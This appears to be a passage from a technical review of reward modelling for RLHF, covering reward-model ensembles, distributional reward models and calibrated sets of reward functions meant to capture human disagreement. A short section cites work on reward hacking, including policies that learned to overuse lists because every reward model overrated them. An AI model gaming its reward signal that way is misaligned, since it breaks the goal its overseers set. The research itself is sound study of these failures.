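Of the four methods, the Bayesian one did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one dataset. Model size and starting point mattered most. Methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from a reward model than from a general language model. Gains shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to larger models being more overconfident.

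For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models examined in detail, the predicted probabilities had a calibration error below 0.1, measured against RewardBench's recorded winners. The upper and lower bounds had an error below 0.01, but a bound counts as wrong only when the observed frequency falls outside it, so even very wide bounds would score well.

The definition of confidence also makes this score unsuitable for finding contested questions. Suppose a model estimates from 10,000 votes that the care-home margin is 0.405. After centring, A scores about 0.20 and B about −0.20, each with an uncertainty of only 0.01. The intervals are far apart, so the prediction counts as confident, even though it gives B a 40% chance of being preferred. A prediction of a 99% preference for A, with the same uncertainty, would get the same credit for confidence.

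### Errors that every member shares

Low spread can also mean all the members are wrong in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies for the assistant task against individual reward models and against an ensemble of five from different pretraining runs. The share of answers containing lists rose to about 50% for policies trained against the ensemble and against three of its members individually. In the annotators' data, only about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. The members all gave lists high scores, so combining them didn't correct the error. The researchers suggest that members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction on text far from their training data.

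Majority labels can create shared errors too, because every member learns from them only that A won. An ensemble trained on such labels therefore has no information about the people who chose B.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why spread can't reveal this. In a simple version of their model, member $j$ scores a response

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

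where $q$ is the response's true quality, $c$ is an error that all members share, and $u_j$ is that member's own error. Averaging over more members reduces the effect of $u_j$ but leaves $c$ untouched. The spread depends only on $u_j$, because $c$ and $q$ are the same for everyone. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never separate the two. If the true quality were one point higher and the shared error one point lower, every member would give the same score as before. Five reward models that all put the care-home margin at 2.2 therefore produce identical scores whether 90% of people prefer A or only 60% do.

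They also calculate how many independent members an ensemble is worth. With $J$ members whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the number is

$$\frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

Afrin and Shihab tested four public reward models, built on three different language-model families, by having them score the outputs of two small language models. The four were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models on one set of outputs and 1.5 on the other. A value of 1.5 implies a correlation of about 0.56 between models, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab cite a similar result by Guneet Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading LLM judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

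The figure of 1.5 may be too low. Nobody knows the true quality of most responses, so Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model. They prove that noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble. In a separate check, two possible reference models had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they didn't provide a consistent measure of quality on the open-ended prompts.

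A better reference would not solve the problem for the care-home question, because the equation assumes that each response has one true quality that is the same for everyone.

### Has anyone compared spread with people's votes?

A short literature search found no study that compares the spread of a reward-model ensemble with several annotators' votes on the same pairs. A researcher could train five reward models on MultiPref, an existing dataset in which four people judged each pair, and apply the detection test that Zhang and colleagues used on single-score and distributional reward models. The researcher would need to analyse tied pairs separately to avoid confusing indifference with disagreement.

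Studies of other classifiers offer indirect evidence. The closest, *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025), measured whether separately trained networks differed more on items with conflicting labels. The correlation was only about 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. Dropout gave a correlation more than twice as high, so the result depends on how researchers produce the varying predictions.

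*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) used two image benchmarks with several human labels per image. A single model's uncertainty correlated with human disagreement at between 0.24 and 0.55, and comparing several similarly accurate models raised the correlation only modestly. On some images, the models all agreed while people's labels were divided. The study leaves standard ensembles of separately trained models to future work.

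An older result supports the distinction between noise in the data and model uncertainty. *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration* (Ghandeharioun, Eoff et al., 2019) used dropout to estimate both in a model that recognises emotions. The estimate of data noise correlated at about 0.3 with annotator disagreement, while the estimate of model uncertainty was useful for finding biases in the training data.

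Spread may be more informative when the predictions differ for reasons that also divide people, rather than because of a change in random seed, which is unrelated to what people want. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a study of content moderation, has one model answer several sub-questions about the same item. The variation among those answers captures human disagreement that the model's confidence in a single answer misses. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), models that predicted each annotator's label separately tracked disagreement better than dropout did. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) builds reward-model ensembles whose members represent different preferences.

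### What spread is good for

Developers can use an ensemble to flag responses that are unlike the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models had almost the same accuracy on familiar text but ranked new text differently, and their rankings diverged further as RLHF moved the policy away from its starting point. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses the largest gap between two members' scores to flag responses that the training data covers poorly, so developers can discard or penalise them.

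This warning could help indirectly with contested questions. A wide spread on the care-home pair would suggest that the training set contains little about ageing parents, and the developer could then ask ten people to vote on the pair. Their votes would show whether opinion is divided, which the spread does not. The developer would also need to collect several votes on some pairs with a narrow spread. Those pairs might be contested too, with the ensemble members agreeing either because the training data documents the split well or because they all learned the majority label.

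Gleave and Irving's results suggest that choosing pairs this way may not help much, although they tested it only on summaries, with a few thousand labels. They note that a similar method, used earlier by Christiano and colleagues in simulated robotics and Atari games, made learning more efficient in about three quarters of the tasks. Those ensembles did not start from a shared pretrained language model.

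## Can a reward model output a distribution that captures disagreement?

Each member of an ensemble returns one score per response, whereas a distributional reward model returns a probability for each possible score. If 60% of people would rate the advice to respect the mother's wish highly and 40% would rate it badly, the model should give both ratings a substantial probability. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this spread represents hidden context, such as differences between people, and not a shortage of data. Collecting more votes should therefore not remove it.

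The distributional models that researchers have tested detect disagreement better than single-score models do, but still not well. This is partly because many of them learn from comparisons, which contain little information about how wide the distribution should be.

### Four designs

The simplest design gives each response a bell curve. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the reward model's single output with two, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a random score from A's curve is higher than a random score from B's:

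$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped function much like the logistic one. As with a Bradley-Terry model, training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A's mean is one point above B's, the formula gives A a 92% chance of winning when both standard deviations are 0.5, and a 60% chance when both are 2.8. A Bradley-Terry model has no standard deviations, so it can express a 60–40 split only by shrinking the difference between the two scores to 0.405.

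A bell curve describes divided opinion poorly because it has a single peak in the middle. If people either love or hate a response, the curve gives most of its probability to lukewarm scores that few people would choose. A categorical model avoids this by giving a separate probability to each score on a fixed list. To predict the vote between responses A and B, it adds the probabilities of all the score pairs in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Suppose the model gives A a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 1, and gives B the reverse. A scores higher with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48, so its predicted share of the vote is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, or 60%.

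A quantile model outputs cut-off points, such as the scores that 10% and 20% of ratings fall below. To learn the 90% point, training penalises a guess that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. The guess with the lowest average penalty is then the score that 90% of ratings fall below. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang and colleagues describe two weaknesses of QRM, a quantile model that Nicolai Dorka published in 2024. Its cut-offs can cross, for example putting the 40% point above the 60% point, which is impossible in a real distribution, and its estimates for the extremes are unstable.

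Wang and colleagues propose a reward model that uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. During training, they blend a response's recorded ratings with random noise, and a small network learns to identify the noise, given the blend and a language model's summary of the text. To score a new response, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in ten steps to produce one set of ratings. It does this 32 times from different noise, and the results form the distribution. The method doesn't limit how many peaks the distribution can have. The added network has about 12 million parameters, compared with 7.5 billion for the language model, and scoring takes about 1.6 times as long as with an ordinary reward model.

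### Measuring hidden context in a dataset

A developer may want to know how much of the variation in people's preferences a reward model can't explain from the text. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapted r-squared, which statisticians use to measure how much variation a regression explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of mean scores across responses}}{\text{variance of mean scores across responses} + \text{average variance within a response}}$$

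If every response had a single certain score, r-squared would be 1. If the mean scores have a variance of 4 across responses and a typical response has a variance of 1 around its own mean, r-squared is 0.8, and hidden context accounts for the other 20% of the variation.

The researchers tested this on the HH-RLHF data described earlier. They trained distributional models on the helpfulness labels alone, the harmlessness labels alone, and both together without marking which was which.

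| Training labels | r-squared, mean and variance | r-squared, categories |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

For the mean-and-variance model, hidden context accounted for 11% and 23% of the variation with each criterion alone, and 47% with both. The categorical model showed the same pattern, so both designs detected that important context was missing from the data.

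A single r-squared value is harder to interpret. The mean-and-variance model had an r-squared of 0.53 when its training labels mixed criteria, but the categorical model had the same value when it trained only on harmlessness labels. A developer can therefore compare datasets using the same model design, but can't treat any particular value as evidence of mixed criteria. Careless votes also make choices less predictable from the text, so a low value doesn't show whether annotators wanted different things or made mistakes.

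The conflict in this experiment was between two labelling instructions, not between people. One person could have produced the same contradiction by following both instructions, and GPT-3.5 relabelled half of the data. The two criteria also conflict sharply on harmful requests, where the more helpful answer is often the more dangerous one. Disagreements about length and layout are more common among real annotators and may be harder to detect.

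### Scoring by a low quantile

A distribution also lets a developer rank responses by something other than their average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1% quantile, the score a response has only a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, so responses with wider distributions lose more points.

Suppose a harmful answer has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, because it is very helpful by one criterion and very bad by the other. A refusal has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, but its 1% quantile is −3.7, compared with −0.7 for the refusal.

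The researchers tested this on the jailbreak pairs described earlier. All the models below trained on both sets of labels.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

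Learning a distribution did not help by itself. Both distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did when responses were ranked by average score. Ranking by the low quantile instead cut the categorical model's rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its helpfulness accuracy. The model trained only on harmlessness labels had an even lower rate, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance.

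These figures describe how reward models scored existing responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a policy against the low quantile, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would make a policy safer or lead it to produce harmful responses for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow distribution.

Low-quantile scoring suits this task because most developers want a serious safety objection to outweigh a gain in helpfulness. It is less obviously right for disagreements between people, where it comes close to giving any small minority a veto. In the care-home example, suppose 60% of people value response A at 1 and 40% value it at −1, with the percentages swapped for response B. Both responses have a 1% quantile of −1, so the rule ranks them equally, below any evasive answer that everybody values at 0. The evasive answer would still rank above A if 98% of people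 valued A at 1 and only 2% valued it at −1.

Ranking answers by their 1% quantile wouldn't help the low-income students in the financial-aid example either. If an answer without the grant is worth 0 to everyone, and the answer that mentions it is worth −1 to 80% of students and 10 to the other 20%, the grant answer's 1% quantile is −1. It ranks lower again, although its average utility is higher.

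Milder versions of the rule have had much smaller effects. Wang and colleagues subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean, which is about the 34% quantile of a bell curve. This improved accuracy at picking the best of several responses in every setting they report, but by only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points.

### Detecting pairs that divide people

Zhang and colleagues tested distributional reward models on real disagreement between annotators, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They started with the mean-and-variance method from 2023 and changed how the model learns.

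The 2023 formula treats the scores of the two responses as independent draws, which can make agreement look like disagreement. Suppose half of the annotators are generous and score response A at 2 and B at 1, while the other half are strict and score A at −1 and B at −2. Everybody prefers A. But if A's score comes from one random annotator and B's from another, A wins only 75% of the time, because a strict score for A is sometimes compared with a generous score for B. Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed the two scores to be correlated during training, with a stronger correlation for pairs that more annotators called a tie.

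The new method also uses more of the information in each vote than the 2023 method, which ignores ties and the strength of preferences. It divides the difference between the two scores into ranges. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction predicts a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 predicts a slight preference, and a larger one predicts a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the annotators' votes.

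A distribution over scores lets a reward model distinguish indifference from polarisation, which a Bradley-Terry score cannot do. When two responses have the same mean score, the predicted votes still depend on the standard deviation of the difference between their scores.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Tie | Slight preference, either way | Significant preference, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
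| 0.5 | 68% | 31% | Less than 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 25% | 62% |

The researchers also trained a categorical model on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings. To measure how divisive a response is, they multiplied the predicted probabilities that it would be rated 1 and 5. The product is zero if the model predicts that everyone would rate the response 3, and highest if it predicts that half would rate it 1 and half 5.

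They then repeated the detection test for strictly diverging pairs, in which guessing gives 0.5 and no single-score model had scored above 0.494.

| Distributional model | Detection, MultiPref | Accuracy on votes, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy on votes, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, 2023 method | 0.549 | 53.3% | 0.573 | 57.4% |
| Mean and variance, new method | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
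| Categories | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The 2023 method did badly on both tasks. Its accuracy was 13 points below the new method's on MultiPref and 11 points below on HelpSteer2. Its detection scores were too close to 0.5 to rule out guessing, since each test set had only about 55 to 75 strictly diverging pairs. The new method was as accurate as an ordinary reward model, and its detection score on MultiPref was clearly above chance, but on HelpSteer2 it was barely better at detection than the 2023 method. The categorical model had the highest score, but on a different dataset from the 0.615, so the two figures don't show which design is better.

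Even 0.648 is modest. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, 120 of which are strictly diverging. If the model's divisiveness scores follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, a threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of the other 880 pairs, or 176, would correctly flag about 46 of the 120. About 21% of the flagged pairs would be strictly diverging, compared with 12% of all pairs. The scores could help a developer decide where to collect more votes, but they are much too unreliable to show whether a particular question is contested.

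### Why comparisons don't determine the spread

The categorical model may have done better partly because it learned from ratings. When a model learns only from wins and losses, many different spreads fit the data equally well.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, published in May 2026, proves this for the mean-and-variance design. The predicted preference depends on the difference in means divided by the combined standard deviation. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves this ratio, and so every prediction, unchanged. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.8 give a 60–40 split, and so do means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 5.6. Adding the same number to every mean also leaves every prediction unchanged.

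This ambiguity would be harmless if it affected only the units. Doubling every reward changes neither R-squared, which is a ratio of variances, nor the ranking by low quantiles.

Contested pairs raise a more serious problem. If two responses have equal means, the formula predicts a 50–50 split whether their standard deviations are both 0.1 or both 10. The votes of a hundred indifferent people and a hundred bitterly divided people therefore fit the same means with any standard deviations, just as they fit the same Bradley-Terry margin. The categorical design has the same weakness when it learns from comparisons. The 60–40 split in the earlier example came from responses that people either loved or hated, but it would also result if everyone gave B a 3 while 80% gave A a 3 and 20% gave it a 4.

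Comparisons with other responses can narrow the range of possible spreads. Suppose two responses both have a mean of 0, but one has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other has 3. Against a poor response with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the uncontroversial one wins almost every time, while the divisive one wins about 84% of the time. This is probably why the method worked in Siththaranjan and colleagues' simulation, which compared a whole range of options. The method gave wide distributions to the options that half the population valued highly and the other half valued at zero. Preference datasets often contain only two responses per prompt, so a reward model has to infer the spread from how people voted on other prompts.

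### Adding two thresholds

The 2026 paper's solution is to ask about each response separately. For every response, the developer records whether it clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one, such as "acceptable" and "excellent". If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of people who say that it clears the low bar $\tau_1$ and the high bar $\tau_2$, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}$$

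where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a share back into a position on the bell curve. The mean is then $\tau_1 + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$.

Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people call a response at least acceptable, including 16% who call it excellent, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 31%, its mean is also 0 but its standard deviation is 2. The second response is more divisive because more people call it excellent and more call it unacceptable. Two answers per person are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation if opinion follows a bell curve.

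*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* combines these labels with ordinary comparisons in one loss. In a simulation, the method recovered both the mean and the variance, unlike methods using only comparisons. But existing preference datasets mostly lack threshold labels, so for real data the researchers generated them by scoring each response with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek language model, then setting the two bars at a low and a high point in the range of scores.

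This makes it harder to interpret the spread as human disagreement. The formula needs the share of people who think a response meets each threshold, but an outside model gives each response only one score, and therefore one pair of yes-or-no answers. The reward model can learn shares only by pooling responses that look alike to it, so the threshold labels teach it how unpredictable the outside model's answers are, not how much people differ. If it could predict those answers perfectly, the labels would push the standard deviation towards zero even for responses that divide people. The comparisons still contain human votes and may counteract this, but they can't determine the spread on their own.

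The method did improve accuracy on RewardBench, where a 3-billion-parameter mean-and-variance model trained on MultiPref scored 73.2% without the threshold labels and 82.1% with labels from Skywork. But the labels also provide information from a strong reward model about the quality of each response, which the baseline models did not receive, so the gain may have little to do with a better estimate of the spread. The differences were smaller on PPE Preference, a benchmark of human preferences. The version trained on MultiPref with labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2%, compared with 59.3% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

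The researchers also found that the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without threshold labels and less so with them. This shows that the standard deviation had become more independent of the mean, but not that it matched human disagreement. The main experiments on real data don't compare the learned variance with the spread of people's ratings. A developer could make that comparison by having several annotators answer the two threshold questions, which would also provide the labels the theory requires.

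### Do people's ratings have two peaks?

A bell curve with the correct width would still misrepresent people who fall into two camps. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for separate clusters in the HelpSteer2 ratings, which they put on a 0-to-4 scale. Helpfulness ratings of the same response differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, formed separate clusters in 28%, and included both low and high scores in 24%.

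These figures probably overstate how often opinion has two peaks, because each response has only three to five ratings. Suppose opinion has a single peak, with 40% of people giving a 2, 20% each giving a 1 and a 3, and 10% each giving a 0 and a 4. Ratings from three people chosen at random would have a gap between them about 40% of the time, so a gap in such a small sample is weak evidence that opinion has two peaks.

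Wang and colleagues then compared their diffusion model's scores with the human ratings on three measures, where lower numbers are better. The Wasserstein distance is the average number of points that probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen-Shannon divergence and L1 distance compare the probabilities of each rating without considering how far apart the ratings are. The most informative baseline ignores the response and always predicts the overall distribution of ratings in the dataset.

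| Rating | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |

For helpfulness, the diffusion model was closer to people's ratings on all three measures than the overall distribution, a baseline that ignores the text. For correctness, the model had the lower Wasserstein distance, but the baseline did better on the other two measures. The model therefore learned something about individual responses, mainly whether their ratings tend to be high or low, but it did not consistently predict the shape of the distribution better than the baseline.

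Much of the 0.8-point distance on a five-point scale may come from the small number of ratings per response. If exactly half of all people would rate a response 0 and half would rate it 4, a perfect prediction of that split would be 0.75 points away, on average, from the ratings of four randomly chosen people. A fair test of the predicted distribution's shape would need many more ratings per response.

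The model's output had separate peaks more often when people disagreed. For helpfulness, it had separate peaks for 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. But separate peaks were also common when people nearly agreed, so if a developer picked out the responses with separate peaks, only about 53% would have ratings at least two points apart, compared with 43% of all responses. This corresponds to a score of about 0.59 on the detection scale used above, though the task is different.

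The model's guidance weight, which sets how strongly the text influences each scoring step, may contribute to the false peaks. At a weight of 1, the samples follow the distribution that the network learned. Wang and colleagues use a default weight of 7 because it scored best on RewardBench 2, at 65.6% compared with 57.6% for a weight of 1. They chose it for how well it ranks responses, and a weight that exaggerates the text's influence may not preserve the spread of human ratings.

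The version of the model that learns only from comparisons also can't show how strongly people prefer one response to another. Its dataset contains no ratings, so the researchers give the winner of each pair a target of 0.5 and the loser a target of −0.5. If 60 people chose response A and 40 chose B, A would have a target of 0.5 sixty times and −0.5 forty times. This produces two peaks whether the hundred people cared deeply or not at all. A more flexible distribution can't fix this, because the comparisons don't include strength of preference.

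### Separating disagreement from ignorance

A wide distribution could mean that people disagree about a response, or that the reward model was trained on few similar responses. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to represent the two separately in *PRISM*. Their reward model, which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset, has eight output heads on a frozen language model, and each head gives a response its own bell curve. The heads' means should represent different preferences, and the width of each curve should represent that head's uncertainty.

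Training has two stages. The heads first learn from comparisons, using an approximation to the chance that a head's score for the winner exceeds its score for the loser:

$$P \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\mu_w - \mu_l}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,(s_w^2 + s_l^2)}}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ are the head's means for the winner and loser, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are its standard deviations. A head with a large standard deviation predicts close to 50–50 and learns less from that pair, which leaves the pair to heads that fit it better. The researchers then freeze the heads and train a router to weight each head based on the prompt and any added context. The final distribution is a weighted mixture of the eight bell curves, so it can have several peaks.

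On RPR, a dataset in which the better response depends on a stated criterion, the heads specialised and split into two groups with opposing preferences. One head best predicted judgements of humour and storytelling, and another best predicted judgements of rigour and factual accuracy. The researchers had not given the heads the criteria, and only afterwards identified what each one specialised in.

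The mixture predicted choices on RPR with an average accuracy of 83.2%, compared with 65.9% for a single Bradley-Terry score. Most of that gain probably comes from the added context, which the single-score model did not receive. Choices are much easier to predict once the input states whether humour or accuracy matters. MiCRo, an earlier mixture model that also uses context, reached 82.2%.

As in the 2023 experiment, the conflicts came from different criteria. Zhou and colleagues simulated inconsistent annotators using the attribute labels in RPR and HelpSteer2. They acknowledge that datasets of genuinely varied preferences are scarce. So nobody has shown that the heads would separate people who put the mother's independence first from people who put her safety first.

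The standard deviations also probably don't measure ignorance. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a nearly identical formula and interpret the same quantity as hidden context, which more data would not remove. The 1 in the new formula's denominator prevents the doubling problem, but any standard deviation still fits a pair with equal means. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe the heads as becoming more uncertain when given conflicting data, which disagreement between annotators produces.

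Their evidence is that the average variance was 25% higher on RewardBench, which the model had not trained on, than on HelpSteer2. The higher variance could reflect unfamiliarity, but the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of questions, and people may disagree more about the questions in one of them. A better test would add single-vote comparisons of one contested type to the training set. The standard deviations should then shrink if they measure ignorance, while the differences between heads should remain.

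Even an accurate distribution has to be reduced to one number for training. Wang and colleagues averaged all 32 samples, and then the 19 attributes their model rates, before using the result in RLHF. Zhou and colleagues converted their mixture into the probability of beating a reference response, and they list the loss of information as a limitation. If the model gave the advice to respect the mother's wish a 60% chance of a high score and a 40% chance of a low one, the policy would receive only a single value in between.

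## Can several reward functions keep what one loses?

A developer can avoid reducing disagreement to one score by training several reward functions and keeping them separate. Each function scores every response according to different preferences, so in the care-home question one might give higher scores to responses that favour independence and another to those that favour safety. These functions should differ in the ways that people do, unlike the members of an ensemble that varies only the random seed, which are all trained to produce the same scores.

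### Pairwise calibration

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, by Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira, proposes a test for such a set. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that prefer one response equals the share of people who prefer it. The functions can have unequal weights. If a set falls short, its calibration error is the average squared gap between the two shares:

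$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big]$$

where $p$ is the share of people who prefer a response and $\hat p$ is the weighted share of functions that do.

Suppose the developer's second question is about a father whose reactions have slowed but who wants to keep driving. One response advises letting him decide, the other taking his keys. If 60% of people prefer response A on the care home and 80% would let the father drive, five equally weighted functions can match both shares exactly. A single function that always ranks the majority's choice higher misses by 40 points on the care home and 20 on driving, so its mean squared error is (0.16 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.10.

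More than one set of five functions fits these shares:

| Function | Care home, both sets | Driving, first set | Driving, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (independence) | Let him drive | Let him drive |
| 2 | A (independence) | Let him drive | Let him drive |
| 3 | A (independence) | Let him drive | Take the keys |
| 4 | B (safety) | Let him drive | Let him drive |
| 5 | B (safety) | Take the keys | Let him drive |

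In the first set, half of the functions that prefer B also favor letting the father drive. In the second, all of them do. Separate score distributions for the four responses contain the 60% and the 80%, but only a set of functions also records which preferences go together. A developer needs this information to predict a user's view on one question from their view on the other, or to train a policy that treats both questions consistently.

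However, pairwise calibration doesn't test the link, because both sets are perfectly calibrated. The developer could tell which set is closer to the truth only by tracing multiple votes to the same person.

A set of reward functions can also match splits in preference that no single score per response can. In the earlier example of three circular rankings, the best Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split on every pair. Using three reward functions, one for each ranking, gives the correct two-to-one split.

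Several reward functions can together match how people split on every pair and still be wrong about which responses people like best. Suppose half of people rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50, and B is nobody's favourite. The pairs split the same way if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then A is nobody's favourite. To distinguish the two populations, we would need annotators to rank three or more responses or pick the best of them.

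### How many functions are enough?

A separate reward function for each person would be perfectly calibrated but impractical. Halpern and colleagues prove that some set of about $1/(4\varepsilon)$ equally weighted functions has an error of at most $\varepsilon$, however large the population.

The proof works like an opinion poll. Suppose we pick $k$ people at random and give each one a reward function that reproduces their preferences. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A to B, the share in the sample has a variance of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. The average squared error of such samples is therefore at most $1/(4k)$, and at least one sample must do no worse than the average. The typical gap between the sample's share and the population's is then at most about 22 percentage points with five functions, 10 with 25, and 5 with 100.

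The theorem guarantees that a good set exists but gives no practical way to find it, since nobody observes people's complete preferences. The researchers also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with a single prompt and exact vote shares for every pair, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

A calibrated set might include a function that almost nobody would endorse. To measure this, the researchers use a disagreement score, the chance that a function and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds

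$$\beta \cdot \Phi_{\min} + (\beta + 1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the lowest score any function could achieve and $\beta$ is a number the developer chooses, at least 2. Outliers can hold at most $1/(\beta-1)$ of the total weight, and the developer can remove them all without raising the error above $(\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 1/(\beta-1))^2$.

This guarantee is useful when people mostly agree. Suppose the best function disagrees with a random person 2% of the time, the set has an error of 0.0001, and $\beta$ is 11. Then functions that disagree with people more than 34% of the time hold at most a tenth of the weight. Removing them leaves a typical gap of at most 11 points.

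The guarantee rules out almost nothing on contested material. In HelpSteer2, the majority's favourite gets an average of 74% of the votes. A function that always chose the majority's favourite would therefore disagree with a random annotator 26% of the time, and its exact opposite 74% of the time. If the set has an error of 0.01, the lowest possible threshold is 2 × 0.26 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.82, so even the opposite function, at 0.74, would not count as an outlier.

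### Training a set on real votes

Halpern and colleagues build the set one function at a time. They train the first function on soft labels. For each pair, they then subtract the set's prediction from the observed share of votes and train the next function on the difference. If the first function scores A higher on a pair that splits 60–40, the set predicts 100% for A, which is 40 points too high, so training pushes the second function towards B. On a pair that splits 95–5, the prediction is only 5 points too high, so the push is weaker. After adding each function, they recalculate all the weights.

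They trained eight functions this way on each of four datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B. Two to four functions were often enough to beat the best possible result for a single function that always sides with the majority, and the gains tapered off at around six. In one dataset, PersonalLLM, the ten "annotators" are reward models.

The baseline is easier to beat than it may seem, because it treats a single reward function as predicting 100% for whichever response it scores higher. A Bradley-Terry model with a margin of 0.405 predicts 60% for response A and would have no error on the care-home pair. The researchers count only which response a function scores higher because they plan to train a separate policy on each function, and they expect a policy's behaviour to depend largely on that ranking.

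To see whether the functions differed, the researchers compared which of 100 answers to the same prompt each one scored highest. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, five functions all gave their highest scores to cautious, neutral answers, though one of these answers stressed spiritual guidance and another stressed which parts historians have confirmed. The researchers selected these prompts as illustrations. A single language model wrote all the candidate answers, so they may not have included a strongly religious or sceptical one.

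### What anonymous votes cannot show

These functions were trained on anonymous votes, so they can't distinguish the careless crowd from the divided crowd in the first section. In both cases, two of the five functions in a calibrated set would score B above A, even if everyone who read carefully preferred A.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study how much a developer can learn from knowing who expressed each preference. They divide the population into user types, each with its own reward function, and assume that people choose at random with odds set by their type's function. The goal is a single policy that maximises the average reward across users.

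Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that if people always vote for their favourite response, it isn't always possible to tell from anonymous votes which response has the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the chance of choosing a response varies smoothly with its reward advantage. They also prove that standard estimation methods can't recover even the variance of people's preferences from anonymous votes.

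Two votes from the same person are enough to estimate that variance. If $q$ is a person's chance of choosing A, its variance across people is

$$\operatorname{Var}(q) = \Pr(\text{the same person chooses A twice}) - \Pr(\text{A})^2$$

In the divided crowd, 60% of people would choose A both times, so the variance is 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24. In the careless crowd, each person has a 60% chance of choosing A each time, so the variance is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.

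This variance can be estimated without asking anyone the same question twice. A network is trained on pairs of different questions answered by the same person to predict how likely one person is to make both choices. It is then applied to the same question entered twice, so it must generalise to a case that the data may not contain. In a simulation with three types, ordinary training favoured a compromise response, while training corrected with this variance favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

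With one vote from every type on every pair, a developer can recover the correct ranking exactly by keeping only the unanimous pairs. Suppose there are three equally common types, one that prefers A by 3 points and two that prefer B by 1 point each, so A is better on average by a third of a point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A gets 49.7% of all votes and narrowly loses. But all three types choose A together 6.9% of the time and B together 2.5% of the time, so A wins 73% of the unanimous votes. This happens because the type with the strong preference rarely votes for B, while the other two often vote for A by chance.

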